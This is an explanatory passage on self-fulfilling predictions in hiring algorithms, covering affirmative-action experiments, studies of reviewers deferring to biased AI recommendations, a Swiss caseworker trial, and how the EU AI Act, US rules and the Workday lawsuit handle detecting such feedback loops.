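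The experimenters asked employers throughout how likely it was that the worker had invested. Their estimates for purple workers rose only slightly during the subsidies. Given these beliefs, employers would have hired purple workers in only 42% of cases without the 200-token subsidy and 47% without the 900-token one, compared with 67% in the sessions with the longer subsidy. Most employers in the shorter versions were responding to the money and had not changed their minds. This fits the theory, since 65% and 69% of purple workers invested during the short subsidies, close to the two-thirds at which hiring is profitable without a subsidy. The theory fits the longer subsidy less well, because 88% invested and employers still cut back when the payments stopped. The averages on their screens still included the early rounds, which probably made employers slow to recognize the improvement.

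The experiment could not have produced a patronizing equilibrium, because a worker in this game who is certain to be hired earns more by investing. Easier hiring therefore always encourages investment. In Coate and Loury's model, the same worker would have no reason to train. The experiment and the model address different concerns about affirmative action, and both may apply in a real workplace.

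Temporary policies may also work in a way that neither game includes. Dianat and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Miller that found some lasting benefits from temporary affirmative action outside the laboratory. Miller's explanation is that employers improved their hiring practices. In the running example, employers would have a test with fewer unclear results, so their belief about the group would matter less.

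### When workers also doubt employers

All these policies rely on members of B applying for the better job if they have a fair chance of getting it. In Craig and Fryer's model they may not, because workers judge employers just as employers judge them. An employer can pay a fixed cost to make its workplace suit a particular group, for example by offering flexible hours. Workers see only an imperfect signal of whether it has done so, and they would rather not work for an employer that hasn't. If few members of B expect a good workplace, few will train or apply. Employers will then have little reason to improve the workplace for them, so the low expectations on both sides will prove correct.

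Craig and Fryer use the model to describe how inequality could have outlasted the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Even if employers had dropped their prejudice on the day it became law, Black workers with long experience of hostile workplaces might still not have found training worthwhile, and employers would then have thought less of those workers.

Policies aimed only at employers or only at workers can fail badly in this model. If no member of B applies, a quota on job offers has no effect, because employers can promise the group any rate of offers without hiring anyone from it. A quota on hires is worse in that case, because employers can comply only by hiring nobody from A, the trusted group. A subsidy to workers' wages can make people so willing to apply that employers gain nothing from improving the workplace. Small groups have a further disadvantage, because improving a workplace for them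 costs the same but attracts fewer workers.

Craig and Fryer instead propose "investment insurance". Using an imperfect version of employers' information, the government judges which workers are qualified and offers a job or payment to any of them that employers turn down. It also rewards employers that appear to have improved their workplaces. Craig and Fryer prove that, in their model, no other policy closes the gap between the groups faster, and that this one cannot harm the group it is meant to help. If the groups differ in size, though, the government has to pay some of the subsidy permanently.

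To add the workers' half of this policy to the running example, suppose the government promises 0.8 to every member of B who gets an unclear result and is turned away. Workers can then count on the benefit of the doubt whatever employers do, so 64% train. Because 84% of the group's unclear results now come from qualified workers, employers accept everyone in the group with an unclear result, and the government has nobody to pay. If the government mistakenly read 5% of failing results as unclear, it would pay about 16 unqualified people out of every 1,000, and more than 60% would still train.

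The promise is cheap only if employers notice the change quickly. If they kept rejecting applicants with unclear test results for a year, the government would have to pay 456 out of every 1,000 members of the group. The government would also need to see the test results, which is much easier if employers log the scores.

Craig and Fryer see Year Up, an American training organization, as a working example. It gives disadvantaged young people six months of training that employers help to design, followed by a six-month internship. It also trains employers to work with the students and hires any student who doesn't get an internship. In a randomized evaluation, participants earned 30% more than the comparison group over two years, whereas 207 other training programs raised monthly earnings by an average of 9.3%. Craig and Fryer call this evidence preliminary and incomplete. Year Up differs from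 other programs in many ways, and the evaluation compared the whole package with no program, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the hiring guarantee.

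## Human review and legal duties

Laws on hiring software require a person to check a model's recommendations, or require employers to count whom they select and keep documents. They mostly avoid quotas and hiring guarantees. The review and documentation duties can expose a self-fulfilling model only if the reviewer, or whoever reads the documents, learns something missing from the model's own records.

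### What a reviewer can add

Suppose the company that gave its commuters ten hours of training instead of forty asks a personnel officer to approve each prediction that someone will quit. The officer checks last year's records, sees that 40% of commuters left, and approves the predictions. This check can only confirm the model's mistake, because the model learned from the same records. An officer who also asked managers how they had treated commuters would learn about the missing training and have a reason to doubt the 40%.

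The officer could also collect new evidence by overriding the model for a random half of the commuters, who would then get full training. Choosing them by judgment would be less informative. If the officer picked the commuters who seemed most committed and few of them quit, the company couldn't tell whether training or commitment was the reason. Hiring an applicant against a model's advice raises the same problem, because the recruiter may have noticed something unusual about that person and the model may still be right about similar applicants.

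In the running example, however, random overrides, like other trial placements, would only confirm employers' belief about group B. The belief would change only if workers heard about the new practice and responded to it.

### How people respond to a model's advice

Human review is common in hiring. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The study tested how much difference a reviewer makes, using 528 online participants in the United States. In each task, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Simulated AI recommendations favored the white candidates, the non-white candidates or neither. The table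 shows the results for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | Chance that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favored white candidates | 75% |
| Strongly favored white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favored non-white candidates | 25% |
| Strongly favored non-white candidates | 9% |

Wilson and colleagues set the moderate bias in favor of white candidates to match what they had measured in real language models. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were about 45 points less likely to favor white candidates when the AI strongly favored non-white candidates. Recruiters probably defer less readily than the experiment suggests, because the participants were not professional recruiters and the candidates were equally good, so following the AI never meant choosing a weaker candidate.

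Professionals also deferred when their pay depended on choosing well. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. One AI model used gender and nationality, and the researchers warned participants that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants followed it as often as others followed a model without those features. Some participants later asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation.

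Recruiters do ignore AI recommendations when their employer lets them. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database for candidates to contact. An algorithm recommended a list of candidates for every vacancy, and recruiters skipped the list for 21,695 vacancies (37%). If recruiters had contacted the algorithm's top choices, women's contact rate would have been 70% of men's. It was 81% when recruiters skipped the list and 85% when they looked at it and also searched for themselves. Recruiters decided which lists to skip, so the kinds of vacancy involved may account for part of the difference.

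These recruiters did their own searches and reached people the algorithm had not listed, which could correct untested assumptions about them. But Jobindex never learns whom its clients hire. It trained the algorithm on candidates' responses to being contacted, so retraining on new responses would help it predict who welcomes a message, but not who does the job well.

Reviewers may do less of this independent searching as models improve. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that better AI gives reviewers more reason to follow it without thinking. That would remove the kind of inconsistent human decisions that the algorithm learned from in Cowgill's experiment.

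### Caseworkers who made weak predictions come true

In the Swiss canton of Fribourg, a prediction partly fulfilled itself despite human review. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, analyze an experiment with 3,183 newly unemployed people and 86 caseworkers from October 2013 to February 2014. Caseworkers and a statistical model separately predicted how long each jobseeker would be out of work. Caseworkers saw the model's prediction for a randomly chosen half of the cases. The canton hoped they would give more support to people predicted to be out of work for a long time.

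The model predicted poorly, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3%. When caseworkers could not see the predictions, people with a short one (90 days or less) were no more likely to find work within three months than people with a medium one (91 to 180 days). When caseworkers could see them, people with short predictions were about seven percentage points more likely to do so. The predictions therefore helped identify who would find work early only when caseworkers could see them.

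The caseworkers had focused on the wrong people from the canton's point of view. Seeing a short prediction instead of a medium one raised the chance of a second meeting within a month by about seven percentage points, while long predictions led to no extra meetings. Yet the predictions hardly changed the caseworkers' own estimates. In the 1,174 cases with a second estimate about three months later, caseworkers who had seen the prediction revised their estimate by only about eight days more than those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

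Arni and Körtner think caseworkers feared blame. If a supervisor can see that the model expected someone to find work quickly, a long spell of unemployment looks like the caseworker's fault. The experiment did not vary what supervisors saw, so this explanation is untested. But caseworkers who saw no predictions did not hold more meetings with people they expected to find work soon, which suggests that caseworkers weren't simply favoring easy cases.

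After twelve months, the effect on finding work was too small to distinguish from chance, and the people who left early did not end up in worse jobs. The canton did not retrain the model on these records, so no feedback loop formed. If it had, the new records would have supported a distinction between short and medium predictions that was absent when caseworkers could not see the predictions.

### The European Union's AI Act

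The AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk when employers use them to recruit and select people, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to personal traits, or evaluate performance. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for these systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

Article 15 comes closest to describing the problem of self-fulfilling predictions. It covers systems that continue to learn once they are on the market or in use. Developers must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, and must deal with any such feedback loops. Compliance could reveal a self-fulfilling model, but only if the article is read broadly. A developer that refits a model once a year and releases it as a new version could argue that the system does not learn in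 use. The commuters' model might not count as biased either, because its 40% prediction matches the records and commuters are not a legally protected group.

Article 10, on training data, fits annual retraining better. It requires developers to look for biases that could lead to discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs. But a developer could do this by comparing groups in the existing data, without finding out how people would have done if managers had treated them differently. Finding that out would take a trial, such as hiding scores from randomly chosen managers, which neither article explicitly requires.

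Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to over-reliance and override their outputs. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study had received a warning but still followed the discriminatory model. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, concluded from the same study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. A self-fulfilling model is even harder to catch because its predictions match the outcomes, so a vigilant reviewer may see no reason to override it.

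The Act also requires automatic logs, which employers must keep for at least six months. That can be too short if the label is whether someone is still employed after a year, because an employer could delete the log before the outcome is known.

### Federal, state and city rules in the United States

The four-fifths ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. An employer whose selection rates fall below it can defend a test by showing that the test is related to the job, for example with evidence that people with higher scores perform better. A self-fulfilling model would produce that evidence. Under the guidelines, employers should keep test scores out of the performance judgments they use to validate a test. This prevents scores from directly influencing supervisors' ratings, but managers can still give better training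 to people with high scores. An employer with balanced selection rates generally doesn't have to validate its test.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, wants to withdraw the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, but no final rule seems to have appeared. According to another National Law Review article, the withdrawal would not change how other agencies use the guidelines. The withdrawal would also leave in place the federal statute that lets workers challenge unjustified disparities.

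New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent audit of automated tools that replace or substantially assist decisions about hiring and promotion. The auditor compares selection rates, or rates of high scores, by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require the audit to examine how people performed after being hired, so these audits have the same limits as other selection-rate audits. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports penalties of up to $1,500 a day per violation.

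State rules also concentrate on discrimination. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, or using zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 1, 2026, prevents employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims, according to Mills. California's regulations, which took effect in October 2025, would help most in detecting self-fulfilling predictions, because they require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years. That is long enough to compare a person's score with what happened to them afterwards, although the regulations do not require employers to do so.

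### *Mobley v. Workday*

The main American court case on AI hiring concerns Workday, a vendor that says more than 11,500 organizations use its software. The plaintiffs allege that its screening tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss their claims, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The court has not decided whether the tools discriminated.

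The court preliminarily approved a group action on age discrimination in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to reject nationwide classes for the other claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each customer configures the features for itself, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. The hearing is on March 9, 2027, according to Mills.

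The dispute over who was scored shows how little applicants can find out for themselves. If the case goes further, the plaintiffs may obtain records that no outside researcher has seen. But they need to show that the tools disadvantaged protected groups, not that the scores changed anyone's later performance. Workday's records also cannot show how rejected applicants would have performed in the jobs.

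### What the rules leave out

Detecting a self-fulfilling model requires the model's scores, data on later outcomes and some variation in how the employer treats people. Someone must also analyze this evidence, and an employer that profits from the model may be unwilling to do so.

| What detection needs | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | American rules, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logged scores | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Four years of data in California; New York City audits need selection or scoring rates |
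| Later outcomes for each scored person | Developers must monitor how systems perform, but no clear duty to link each score to an outcome | Not required |
| Deliberate variation | Not required | Not required |
| Access for outside researchers | Regulators can demand documents and data; researchers have no such right | Plaintiffs can obtain records through the courts; researchers depend on consent |

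Researchers have so far relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. Bommasani and colleagues describe their work on pymetrics as the first study of one vendor's live hiring decisions across several employers, and Kaya works for Jobindex. Companies that expect embarrassing results have less reason to cooperate, so the published studies may give too favorable a picture. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms. A similar rule could let them request scores and outcomes, with names removed, from large hiring vendors.

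American regulators are moving in the opposite direction. In December 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring employers to report their workers' race and sex (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex*). Those reports could show where a group was largely missing from an employer's workforce, which is where a belief about that group is most likely to go untested. They contained no scores, so they could not have revealed a self-fulfilling model.

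### The case against stronger duties

Experiments are expensive, and most employers are too small to learn much from one, so a duty to experiment would make sense only for large vendors, employers and agencies. Random assignment is feasible at that scale. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between them, while human recruiters made every hiring decision. The AI interviews produced 12% more job offers and 17% higher retention after 30 days. Comparing two ways of interviewing, as that trial did, is less risky than hiring people a model has rejected. Hiding scores from some managers should also cost little for an employer that worked without them until recently.

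Privacy is a harder problem, because linking scores to performance, pay and ethnicity for years would create sensitive files that an employer could misuse or lose. Jobindex stopped asking jobseekers for their gender and age in 2021 so that recruiters would not consider them. Kaya and Bogers then had to infer many candidates' gender from their first names to check for bias. The EU's 2026 amendment somewhat eases this conflict between privacy and bias checks by extending the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An employer can sometimes test whether a score is self-fulfilling without knowing anyone's race or sex, for example by hiding scores from some managers.

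Deliberate variation also carries legal risk. On June 29, 2026, the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on those guidelines as a defense. An employer that gave extra interviews to one racial group to test a belief about it would risk a discrimination claim. Choosing at random from all rejected applicants, or choosing at random which managers will not see scores, avoids favoring anyone because of race or sex. However, a trial that showed harm could still become evidence against the employer that ran it. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by protecting employers that report such results and promptly correct the model, though injured workers would still need to be able to sue.

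Nobody has shown a deployed workforce model to be locked in, and critics can also argue that regulators might do more good by pursuing ordinary discrimination. Fribourg's experiment supports only part of the concern, because the predictions changed outcomes without the model being retrained on the results, and the people affected found work sooner. But the lack of proof is weak evidence of safety when employers don't have to keep the records that could provide it. As a modest first step, regulators could require large employers and vendors to keep the models' scores until the outcomes are known and to give approved researchers access to both. Some experiments would still be necessary, because researchers often cannot use ordinary records to separate the effect of a score from the effect of the worker's characteristics. Public agencies are a sensible place to start, because they can hide predictions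 from caseworkers in randomly chosen cases, as Fribourg did, without denying anyone a job.
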